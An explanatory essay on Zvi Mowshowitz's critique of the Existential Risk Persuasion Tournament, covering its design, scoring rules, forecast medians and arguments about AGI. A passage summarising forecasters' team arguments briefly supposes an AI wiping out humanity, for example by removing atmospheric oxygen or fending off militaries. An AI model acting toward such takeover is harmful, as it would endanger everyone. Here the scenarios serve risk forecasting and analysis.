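# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

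## The tournament and the forecasts in dispute

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. The AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, gave a median of 0.38%. FRI published these results in July 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, argued that the low numbers reflected little thought and poor incentives, and that they should hardly change our probabilities.

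The strength of that criticism depends on who the forecasters were, what they did for four months, and what FRI paid them for, none of which a headline median shows.

### What FRI wanted to learn

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at FRI, described how the project began in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his estimates of the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources. Many people cited the table, but it held only one person's estimates, and Ord was not a specialist in most of the fields it covered. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of many people on the same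 set of risks and could not find one.

Much of the difficulty lay in defining terms, since "AI risk" in earlier writing could mean anything from public annoyance to the death of everyone. FRI spent about six months writing its questions, and Karger mentions three pages on what counts as an existential catastrophe from AI. The XPT defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and it counts any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. A future in which AI systems take permanent control but most people go on living counts as neither. This affects how to read the results, because some people who worry about AI worry about that outcome.

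Most research on forecasting accuracy concerns events that have a likelihood between 20% and 80% and resolve soon. Extinction by 2100 differs on both counts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. FRI also wanted to test ways around these problems and to see whether people who disagree about such risks can persuade one another when they have a financial incentive to do so.

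The tournament's remaining aim will take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* sets out a plan to compare the same people's accuracy on questions that come due in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the people who do well on the early questions also hold distinctive views about the end of the century, that would be some reason to listen to them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* still lists this as an open question, to be revisited as the 2030 questions resolve.

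### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results jointly with FRI, gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the accompanying table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The two counts are almost certainly swapped, which would make the correct split 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

The superforecasters earned the name in Tetlock's earlier tournaments by forecasting such things as the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold. FRI approached many of them personally and posted on their forum. To recruit experts, Tetlock's team advertised in the spring of 2022 for people who had studied existential risk, "formally or informally", and who could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Two analysts then sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater helped settle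 disagreements. The experts covered AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate and existential risk in general, so there were rather few in each field. The AI experts' medians are based on about 30 people, and Karger puts the number of nuclear experts at roughly ten.

Neither group was a random sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement pointed to two figures in the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The expert medians may be too high, since the experts came disproportionately from a community worried about AI risk.

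Karger also sees selection effects in the other direction. The most alarmed experts may have thought they had better things to do than spend 50 hours on a forecasting exercise. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks. Had they joined, the superforecasters' estimates might have been even lower. Nobody knows how large any of these effects are, so it would be a mistake to assume that they cancel out.

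### Four stages

Participants first worked alone, giving probabilities and reasons before seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. Next, it merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other directly. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

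Every participant had to answer the core questions on extinction and catastrophe, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could choose to answer more. FRI asked for written rationales as well as numbers at every stage. Karger estimated that participants wrote more than five million words.

The tournament was much more involved than a simple survey, but it also spread participants' attention over a very large number of topics, of which AI was one.

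### What earned money

The advertisement promised between $2,000 and $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy. For the short-run questions, FRI could pay for accuracy in the ordinary way, by waiting for the outcomes and applying a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting the probability they believe.

The quadratic rule is the best-known example. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. The expected penalty is then

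*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the term (*p* − *q*)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. For very unlikely events, however, misreporting barely raises the expected penalty. A forecaster who believes 1% but reports 0.1% adds 0.000081 to an expected penalty of 0.0099, an increase of less than one per cent. So even when the outcome becomes known, this rule gives people hardly any financial reason to think hard about the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand.

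For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what others will forecast. The rationale is that if a forecaster expects the others to reason carefully from the evidence, her best guess at their answer is her own best guess at the truth. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the idea on questions with checkable answers, randomly assigning forecasters to different payment rules. Reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as payment for being right did, and forecasters under either rule beat the control group.

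That is a respectable result, but an experiment on checkable questions cannot show whether people who are good at predicting their peers' forecasts are also good at forecasting as far ahead as 2100. Hadshar acknowledges that reciprocal accuracy is associated with short-range accuracy, but that nobody has established the same link for long-range forecasts.

On each long-run question in the XPT, participants gave their own probability and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. By Hadshar's description, the reciprocal score depended only on these predictions, so a superforecaster who put AI extinction at 0.38% earned money for predicting other participants' numbers accurately, not for the 0.38% itself. Participants who predicted well also tended to give lower risks themselves, so anyone who distrusts the payment rule has some reason to doubt that high scorers'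 low forecasts are especially reliable.

FRI also rewarded arguments, which is the "persuasion" in the tournament's name. It offered prizes for good rationales, and the announcement describes bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other people's forecasts accurately.

Under the tournament's rules, the disputed probabilities that made the news, those for extinction from AI by 2100, are honest only in the sense that forecasters had no direct financial reason to misreport them. Forecasters also had no direct financial reason to make them accurate.

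### The medians

The table gives median forecasts for 2100, taken from Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute and Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris. In the rows on a single cause, "experts" means specialists on that cause where there were any. The last column shows the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
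| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

(At one point in the interview Karger gives the AI extinction figures as 6% and 1%. Those are the figures for extinction from any cause.)

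The two groups agree almost exactly on the risks in the bottom row, such as asteroids. Asteroid impacts have left a geological record, which provides a base rate, or how often such events have happened before. Karger concludes from this agreement that something other than a general habit of exaggerating small probabilities must explain the experts' higher forecasts on AI and nuclear war. This seems right as far as it goes, but it remains possible that the experts exaggerate only where there is no such record.

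The groups differ most on AI when the gap is measured in percentage points. AI stands out much less when the gap is measured as a ratio, since the nuclear experts' forecast exceeds the superforecasters' by nearly the same factor. Ratios are more useful for multiplying a probability by the size of a loss, because removing a risk eight times as high is worth eight times as much. If the goal is to keep the total risk under, say, 5%, percentage points are the better measure.

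The experts and superforecasters also differed by a smaller factor over longer horizons. Their median probabilities of AI extinction by 2030 were 0.02% and 0.0001% respectively, a factor of 200. For 2050 the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a factor of about 37, and for 2100 the factor was eight.

Forecasts this small may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey, the general public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity to comments on FRI's announcement, guessed that the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because most experts arrived with considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect would matter, because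 the sixfold or eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters is tiny by comparison.

The superforecasters gave AI risk a low probability but did not dismiss it. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked to allocate $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, and only in the survey after the tournament.

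### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and even though they could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, also reports that neither side "materially moved the other's views". Both findings concern the questions about risk. On the 45 shorter-run questions, FRI had too few early forecasts to compare with the late ones, which Karger acknowledges as a flaw in the design.

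The journal article offers an explanation for the stalemate. If the participants were ideal Bayesians, who revise their probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants, four months of shared evidence should have brought them closer together. The stalemate is less puzzling if they were ordinary people looking for confirmation of what they already thought, and doing so more freely when events were less likely to prove them wrong. In support, the article reports that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

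This is suggestive, but other explanations fit. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100, without any bias. The proponents' overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain away, but they do not show that the other side listened well.

Whatever the cause, the stalemate limits how much we can learn from the final medians. FRI designed the stages so that the last forecasts would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement, but each group finished with roughly the opinions it started with.

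## Did the forecasters have the time and the incentive to think about AI?

In July 2023, Mowshowitz used one sentence of his weekly AI post to explain why he thought the superforecasters had failed to give reasonable answers. He said they had spent very little time thinking about existential risks, especially from AI, and had little incentive to think harder, because nobody can ever punish a forecaster for putting the chance of extinction too low. He added that the standard for counting as a superforecaster had reportedly not been high, and referred readers to a more detailed discussion he had written earlier.

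A week later, in *AI #21* (2023), Mowshowitz wrote that the tournament had failed to produce good thinking about existential risk or serious engagement with it. He argued that we should conclude that such engagement is hard to create and the incentives are tricky, and change our probabilities "essentially not at all".

A lack of effort isn't enough to establish that last step. People who have not studied a question tend to fall back on a default, which here is that the world will go on. If the superforecasters never got past that default, that would explain why four months of argument did not change their views. But it would not show that the default is wrong, and we still would not know what forecast they would have given after a year's reading.

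### How much time they had

*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), the call for volunteers from Tetlock's team, listed four main subjects: AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. The minimum commitment was 36 to 48 hours in total. Split evenly, that is nine to 12 hours on AI, including time spent on short-run questions such as the cost of training runs. Many participants surely did more. Karger's estimate of five million words works out to about 30,000 per person across all subjects.

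Most superforecasters also arrived without much background in existential risk. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of participants, only 11% of superforecasters reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 44% of experts. So "very little time" seems a fair description of what the typical superforecaster had spent on the subject, at least by the standards of people who work on it.

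This criticism applies much less to the experts, and their median for AI extinction was still only 3%. The 44% covers experts in all fields, so the AI specialists may have been above or below it. Someone who thinks time spent on the subject matters most has a reason to prefer the experts' figure to the superforecasters', but not to ignore both.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whose summary of the results Mowshowitz was discussing, doubted that even a smart person could understand the risk of extinction from AI after a couple of months of back-and-forth alongside a dozen other questions. One of Alexander's readers replied that the subject is much easier than quantum physics, since the arguments contain no long proofs or experimental data, and that the participants had probably met the idea before and found it implausible.

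The basic argument that AI poses an existential risk takes a few minutes to explain, but the objections and the replies to them take much longer. Someone who stops at the first objection that sounds convincing will feel that they have understood the argument and rejected it. Others will find it hard to tell them apart from someone who has read everything and is still unconvinced.

Mowshowitz had the same difficulty when he looked for signs of low effort in the forecasts themselves. Alexander had noticed that forecasters extended a trend smoothly wherever the data showed one, and that elsewhere the superforecasters consistently gave lower estimates than the experts. Mowshowitz thought this was a good strategy in general, and consistent with forecasters not having examined the arguments in detail. But forecasters who had examined the arguments and found them weak would have done the same.

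### What participants remember

Peter McCluskey took part as a superforecaster and was one of the more worried about AI. He described the experience in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023). According to Mowshowitz, McCluskey got little substantive engagement from the others and met a lot of suspicion that AI was all hype, and even the objection that AI would not understand causality. McCluskey also pointed out that these conversations took place in the summer of 2022, so the results might already be out of date.

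Another participant told Mowshowitz that the engagement had been good and serious but hadn't changed anyone's mind. Mowshowitz reported this even though it contradicts his main claim.

Participants who commented on Alexander's summary were mostly more critical of the discussion. One believed that FRI had counted them as a superforecaster but said they really weren't one. This participant said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, rated it barely above an ordinary internet argument, and recalled one member who held that humanity cannot go extinct unless God decides it. Elsewhere, a second participant complained of baffling, low-effort answers and thought FRI had not been very strict in selecting superforecasters. These two comments are the best support for Mowshowitz's remark about standards, but they are two people's impressions of the few teams they saw.

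A third participant agreed with much of McCluskey's criticism but thought most of the AI-worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with the substantial critiques of their position.

Testimony like this is hard to weigh, because people who fail to persuade a group of strangers will naturally suspect that the strangers weren't listening, and neither camp persuaded the other. If both camps are right about their opponents, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both somewhat less credible.

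The complaints about format are more useful because people with quite different views on AI made them. The participant who found the worried camp shallow thought the online format worked well enough when people disagreed by degrees, but badly on AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals. One commenter on FRI's announcement said that people were putting in less effort by the time superforecasters and experts met, because everyone had been participating for months. The first team stage had required activity on the forum, but the later exchange did not. Another commenter doubted that people could work through such complex arguments in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. A third engaged less than intended because the tournament required so much work.

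A biology expert wished that FRI had asked fewer questions, and admitted having nothing to contribute on AI and going along with everyone else's forecasts. This didn't affect the AI experts' median, which excludes biologists. But if many superforecasters did the same, their median reflects far fewer independent opinions than forecasts.

Forecasters faced pressures in other directions too. One person who dropped out early found the long list of extinction questions a little like a push poll, because it seemed to assume that the risks were substantial. Another commenter suspected that participants had treated Ord's 10% for AI, which appeared in the question materials, as the highest respectable estimate and hadn't wanted to go above it. Nobody has measured either effect.

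The way the superforecasters were recruited makes their failure to engage look worse, if anything. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some superforecasters were too dismissive of the experts to take part, so those who did take part had at least agreed to debate them. FRI later gave a smaller group much more time on AI alone, which is a better test of Mowshowitz's explanation than anyone's memories of 2022.

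Evidence from the tournament suggests Mowshowitz is right that serious engagement is hard to create, but that doesn't mean more engagement would have raised the superforecasters' estimates.

### Why nobody can punish a low forecast

Mowshowitz's point about incentives is easier to check because it is partly arithmetic. The table shows what probability *p* a forecaster should report under three payment rules if she believes there is a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100.

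| What decides the payment | Expected penalty | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, whatever it is | 0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9*p*² | 10% |
| The outcome, but only if humanity survives | 0.9*p*² | 0% |
| The other group's median | (*p* − *m*)², plus a constant | *m*, the median she expects |

Under the ordinary squared-error rule, a forecaster who believes extinction is 10% likely does best by reporting 10%. Her expected penalty is then 0.09, compared with 0.10 if she reports zero. But the penalty for a low report applies only if everyone is dead. Without that term, her expected penalty is smallest when she reports zero. The same is true for a forecaster who believes extinction is 90% likely, so we could not infer what anyone thinks from the reports.

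A stricter scoring rule doesn't help, because after extinction nobody would be left to impose the penalty. In their 2022 paper on judging existential risks, Karger and colleagues recommended a logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This rule is much more sensitive to small probabilities. A forecaster who believes 1% but reports 0.1% increases her expected penalty by about a quarter, compared with less than one per cent under the squared-error rule. If she calls something impossible and it happens, her penalty under the logarithmic rule is infinite.

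So Mowshowitz is right about any tournament that pays for accuracy on extinction itself. Before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues described a version of this problem, writing that organisers who reward only accuracy cannot encourage effort when the truth stays unknown. The XPT used reciprocal scoring, so its payments did not depend on whether humanity survived to 2100.

The lack of punishment also poorly explains the gap between the two groups. Experts and superforecasters worked under the same rules, but the experts' median forecast for AI extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. The gap is nearly as large for an AI catastrophe, which could leave up to 90% of humanity alive to hold forecasters to account. At most, the lack of punishment might have lowered everyone's forecasts.

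Reputation may still have had some influence. A forecaster who says 10% may be ridiculed if the world survives, but if it doesn't, nobody will be left to criticize one who said 0.1%. No payment rule can remove that asymmetry. But the forecasts were for a date almost 80 years away, and it seems unlikely that many participants were worrying about how they would look in 2100.

Penalising low forecasts more heavily might restore the balance, and some scholars favour this because underestimating an existential risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues rejected the idea because they wanted forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to allow for the stakes afterwards. That seems better, since a deliberately inflated forecast is of little use to anyone who doesn't know how much it was inflated.

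### What reciprocal scoring rewards instead

Suppose the forecaster who puts the probability at 10% expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. Under reciprocal scoring she should predict 0.4%. FRI can check her prediction as soon as the forecasts are in, whether or not the world ends later, and she loses money if she guesses too low. This answers Mowshowitz's objection as he stated it.

It is less obvious why reciprocal scoring should make anyone think about AI. Karger and colleagues explain the method with an example in which three forecasters estimate the death toll from pandemics over the next century. Each can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win the prize only if they all give the same answer. If two of them are going to say zero, the third should too. The same holds for the other two answers, so agreeing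 on zero with no effort is as stable as agreeing on 500 million after serious modelling.

The organisers can rule out outcomes in which forecasters skip the work by persuading everyone that at least one forecaster will always do it, and that all who do it will reach the same answer. The second claim looks badly wrong for AI, since the experts and superforecasters spent months on the problem and still disagreed widely.

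The paper's formal model shows what happens then. Write *t* for the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth and *m* for what she expects others to say on average. If *a* is the weight she puts on being right and *b* is the size of the prize for agreeing with the others, her best report is

(*at* + *bm*) / (*a* + *b*).

In the model, everyone receives unbiased evidence about the same truth, so a forecaster expects the others' average to match her own estimate and reports what she believes. If she believes 10% but expects the others to say 0.4%, giving the two figures equal weight leads her to report 5.2%, and a bigger prize lowers her report further.

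The XPT avoided this blend by asking for the two numbers separately and paying only for the prediction of others. The forecaster therefore had a financial reason to find out what the other participants thought, and a reason to study AI only so far as it helped her do that. If she had an excellent argument that the superforecasters had heard and rejected, it was worth nothing to her reciprocal score. Mowshowitz complained of too little incentive to think about AI, and on this point the design answers him only in part. (The prizes for good rationales did reward thinking about the subject, or at least writing well about it.)

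Karger and colleagues anticipated several of these difficulties. They warned that reciprocal scoring fails if forecasters think the others are biased and copy the bias, and they wrote that "the unknowability of priors is critical". Their remedy was to use superforecasters, whose records give everyone reason to expect honest work. But XPT participants also had to predict the experts, who had no such record, and after months of discussion they must have had a fair idea of the experts' general leanings on AI.

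The paper also has a remedy for private information. If each person has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, a team of 50 will miss it only about 0.5% of the time, so a forecaster who has read it can assume that the other team has too. This works for facts that anyone would accept on reading them, but most of the arguments about AI were ones that people read and then disagreed about.

The proposed remedy for laziness was to require participants to contribute regularly and visibly to team debates. According to the participant's account above, that requirement had lapsed by the time the superforecasters and experts met, when it would have been most useful.

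### Good predictors and low forecasts

FRI found that participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates for every source of risk. Since people who predict others well also tend to do well on short-run questions, one could take this as support for the low estimates. It also suggests that the forecasters with low estimates were not simply ignoring everyone else, because they had a fairly good idea of what the others would say.

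However, the same pattern could appear without any difference in judgement. People often assume that others think much as they do. Because most forecasts in the tournament were low, someone with a low forecast could assume this and be roughly right, while someone who forecast 20% would be far off. Karger and colleagues reported in their 2025 journal article that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-run forecasts, which is what we would expect if forecasters were making this assumption.

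The scoring could add to the effect. In their 2022 paper the designers describe a prize that depends on the squared distance between a prediction and the other team's median. Two participants could each be wrong by a factor of ten about the superforecasters' 0.38%, with one guessing 0.038% and the other 3.8%. The second misses by ten times as many percentage points, so the penalty is 100 times as large. If FRI scored the XPT this way, erring on the low side did carry a smaller penalty, though not because everyone would be dead. A score based on ratios would treat the two mistakes equally.

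The Forecasting Research Institute has since compared the forecasts with real events, which avoids both problems. On the questions that have resolved so far, it found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, even though those who gave low estimates of the risk were better at predicting other participants' forecasts.

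## Do the low forecasts take advanced AI seriously?

Some of the reasons people gave for low forecasts are good. Each team in the tournament wrote up its members' main arguments, and Hadshar then summarised them. The summary doesn't separate superforecasters' arguments from experts', so we don't always know who made a given argument for low forecasts.

### Why killing everyone looked so hard

The most common argument was about logistics. The XPT counts an event as extinction only if almost nobody survives. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand live in uncontacted tribes. An AI that wanted to get rid of its rivals would have little reason to search every island and jungle village for people who could not threaten it. Another team compared such people to raccoons, which humans don't bother to exterminate.

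Some forecasters doubted that AI systems would have a motive to wipe out humanity. They thought AI systems might find humans useful, or might look for resources in space, where machines have a natural advantage. Others expected humans to fight back. To do without us, an AI would need mines, chip factories and robots, and one team thought several of the world's armed forces would attack it while it was acquiring them. Some participants also doubted that AI would get that far. They thought AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, would need new breakthroughs and not just larger models, and that enthusiasts had been wrong about this before.

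The teams also recorded replies. An AI would not have to track people down individually if it made the planet uninhabitable, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, or by cooling the Earth because computers run better in the cold. The argument from remote tribes doesn't work against side effects on that scale, although someone still has to explain how an AI would remove the oxygen.

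Disagreement about the logistics of killing everyone explains little of the gap between the two groups. Dividing a group's median forecast for AI extinction by its median for an AI catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. (It is rough because a ratio of two medians need not match any one person's opinion.) The result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. The groups disagree much more about whether AI will kill at least 10% of humanity, where their medians differ by a factor of almost six.

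The same calculation for other risks suggests that the superforecasters did not see AI as just another weapon. These are their medians for 2100, from Hadshar.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

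(FRI asked about engineered pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.)

One sceptical participant later explained the low forecasts by listing about a dozen steps that would all have to happen before AI could wipe us out, including superintelligence, cheap robots, enough electricity, acceptance by governments and a failure of monitoring. People who differ only moderately about each step can differ widely about extinction. Someone who gives each of 12 steps a 90% chance ends up with 28% for the whole chain, while someone who gives each step 70% ends up with 1.4%.

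The steps aren't independent. A superintelligent AI might design the cheap robots itself, find the electricity and persuade governments. If the first four steps have a 70% chance each and the other eight then follow almost automatically, the combined probability is about 24%. The participant accepted that some steps become more likely once others have happened. How much more likely depends on what one thinks advanced AI would change, and Mowshowitz criticizes the forecasts on this point.

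### Records, base rates and worried experts

Readers who can't judge these arguments can still consider the forecasters' track records. Superforecasters have a good record on geopolitical and economic questions, and Hadshar suggests that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. They usually start from a base rate and move away from it reluctantly. No technology has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so this method produces a low forecast here.

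There are also reasons to doubt the experts' higher forecasts. According to FRI's full report, the experts were more than four times as likely as the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. People who fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, and their funding and standing may then depend on it. The five AI experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts had a median forecast of 0.24% for human extinction from AI, lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

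I would not put much weight on five people, and the meetup figures are ambiguous. Some experts may have gone to meetups because they were already worried, and others may have become worried because they had studied the arguments.

Hadshar concedes that there is little evidence that the superforecasters' record extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally even on the tournament's short-run questions. The superforecasters beat the experts at predicting other people's forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting one another's. Many of them had spent years discussing forecasts together.

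A good record is also very weak evidence of accuracy on small probabilities, because superforecasters earned the title under the squared-error rule, which penalises errors in that range very lightly. Suppose two forecasters face 100 independent events, each with a true probability of 1%. One forecasts 1% every time and the other forecasts zero. Their expected total penalties are 0.99 and 1.00. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said zero gets the better score. Superforecasters' records are good evidence that they can recognise an unlikely event, but give little reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%.

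### How far Alexander deferred

In his July 2023 essay "The Extinction Tournament", Scott Alexander asked whether the results obliged him to change his own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction from AI. They made him uncomfortable, because he generally thinks people should listen to experts and to forecasters with good records. As a compromise, he considered acting on the panel's estimate while still telling people his own, so that anyone who averaged the two would not count the panel twice.

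Alexander doesn't seem to have deferred much in the long run. In a later post, *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. The XPT forecasters answered a different question, but his 20% is much closer to 33% than to 0.38%.

Alexander also asked how much the superforecasters would have raised their forecasts by the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He used Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as a guide. Its estimate for an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since the tournament. If the superforecasters' estimate had risen by the same factor, it would have gone from 2.13% to about 5%, and their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause would have gone from 9% to about 11%.

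But he thought the main news since 2022 was that AI might arrive sooner, and most participants had already expected AGI by 2100. On that view, the news should not change a forecast for 2100 much.

I think this understates the importance of timing. If AGI arrives in 2035 rather than 2095, it would have 65 years instead of five in which it could kill everyone before the 2100 deadline, and people would have less time to make it safe before it arrives.

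### An AGI that changes nothing

In *AI #21*, Mowshowitz agreed that the superforecasters had expected AGI, with a median probability of about 75% by 2100, but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that their other forecasts for 2100 looked much like a continuation of the past, and should have looked very different if they had really taken in the prospect of AGI. He called the result "a sterile AGI" and compared it to *Futurama*, a cartoon in which people live alongside intelligent robots and life goes on much as before. He thought such a world made no sense, and that he could safely ignore the extinction estimates of anyone who expected it.

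One of his examples was natural pandemics. Alexander had estimated from past plagues a 20% chance of a very deadly pandemic by 2100, and thought that better medicine made the experts' 8% and the superforecasters' 4% reasonable. Mowshowitz objected that the world now has far more people and is changing much faster. He added that AI would either greatly help us fight disease or kill everyone, so the risk should not stay the same from year to year.

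This example is weak because several of the changes he lists push in opposite directions, so a forecaster could consider them all and still predict a fairly steady rate. The superforecasters' 4% forecast was also already far below the historical figure.

His other example was global temperature. The forecasts for 2100 showed no sign that AGI would give us better power plants, carbon capture or safe ways to cool the planet. However, a median forecast can look ordinary even when the forecaster sees a large chance of a dramatic change. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 75% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of fixing the climate. That makes the chance of a fix 37.5%, which is less than half, so her median temperature could still come from a future without one.

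Mowshowitz said he saw no questions about more ordinary features of 2100, such as the size of the economy. The tournament did include one about economic growth, and it supports his argument better than either of his own examples. FRI asked whether, by 2100, world output would rise in a single year to more than 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75%.

The table lists this alongside related medians from Hadshar's account of the timeline questions. "Survey" means the unpaid questionnaire FRI sent after the tournament.

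| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2100 (tournament) | 75% | 87% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 (tournament) | 2.75% | 25% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 (survey) | 3% | 5% |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 15% |
| AGI by 2070, defined by its economic effects (survey) | 13% | 20% |

A 75% chance of AGI and a 3% chance of explosive growth do look odd together, but the threshold for explosive growth, 15% a year, is very high. An economy that grew by 10% a year for 30 years would become 17 times as large without ever reaching that threshold, so a low forecast for explosive growth doesn't imply that little would change.

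The AI experts' forecasts are a bigger problem for Mowshowitz's argument. The 25% in the table comes from only five AI experts. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. If a low growth forecast disqualifies a forecaster, it disqualifies many of the experts too, and we have to discard their 3% forecast for extinction along with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

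### Whose inconsistency?

Medians on two questions don't show that any one person holds both opinions. Suppose 31 forecasters answer both questions. Fifteen say 80% for both AGI and explosive growth, another 15 say 2% for both, and the last says 75% for AGI and 2.75% for growth. The medians are then 75% and 2.75%, as in the tournament, although only one forecaster expects AGI without explosive growth.

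The real forecasters were probably not so neatly divided, but the medians alone can't rule out such a division. All 88 superforecasters answered the extinction question, but only about 30 answered the AGI question and 34 the growth question, and those two groups may not have been the same people. To ignore someone's extinction forecast on Mowshowitz's grounds, we would have to look at that person's other answers.

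Mowshowitz did not mention a clearer inconsistency in the survey. FRI defined transformative AI purely by growth, as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. The probability of such a year by 2100 must be at least as high as the probability by 2070, yet the AI experts' medians were 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. If the same 23 experts answered both questions, at least one of them contradicted themselves, and probably several did, because consistent answers could not produce a lower median for 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with medians of 3.8% and 3%.

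The most likely explanation is that the words "transformative AI" made people think of AI, and a question about growth alone did not. This is good evidence for Mowshowitz's suspicion that forecasters failed to apply their beliefs about AI to other subjects. But the experts also failed to do this, and their medians on the two questions were further apart.

### What "AGI" meant

The 75% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. If he was unavailable, a panel of people who know his work well would decide instead. Bostrom could affirm that a machine was AGI even if it was too expensive to replace most workers.

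In the survey, FRI defined AGI as AI that can cheaply and fully substitute for human labour, or that changes the world about as profoundly. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. On the Bostrom question they had said 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and a straight line between those figures gives about 42% for 2070. The comparison is imperfect because more people answered the survey, but it suggests that many superforecasters took the AGI in the tournament question to be much less powerful than what Mowshowitz had in mind.

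Mowshowitz could reply that this is the forecasters' mistake, since machines as capable as people would soon transform the economy regardless of what Bostrom said about them. Delays in adoption partly answer this. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who expects AGI fairly soon, gives only an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it. But a delay of 10 or 20 years does not explain why growth would stay ordinary until 2100, unless AGI arrives very late.

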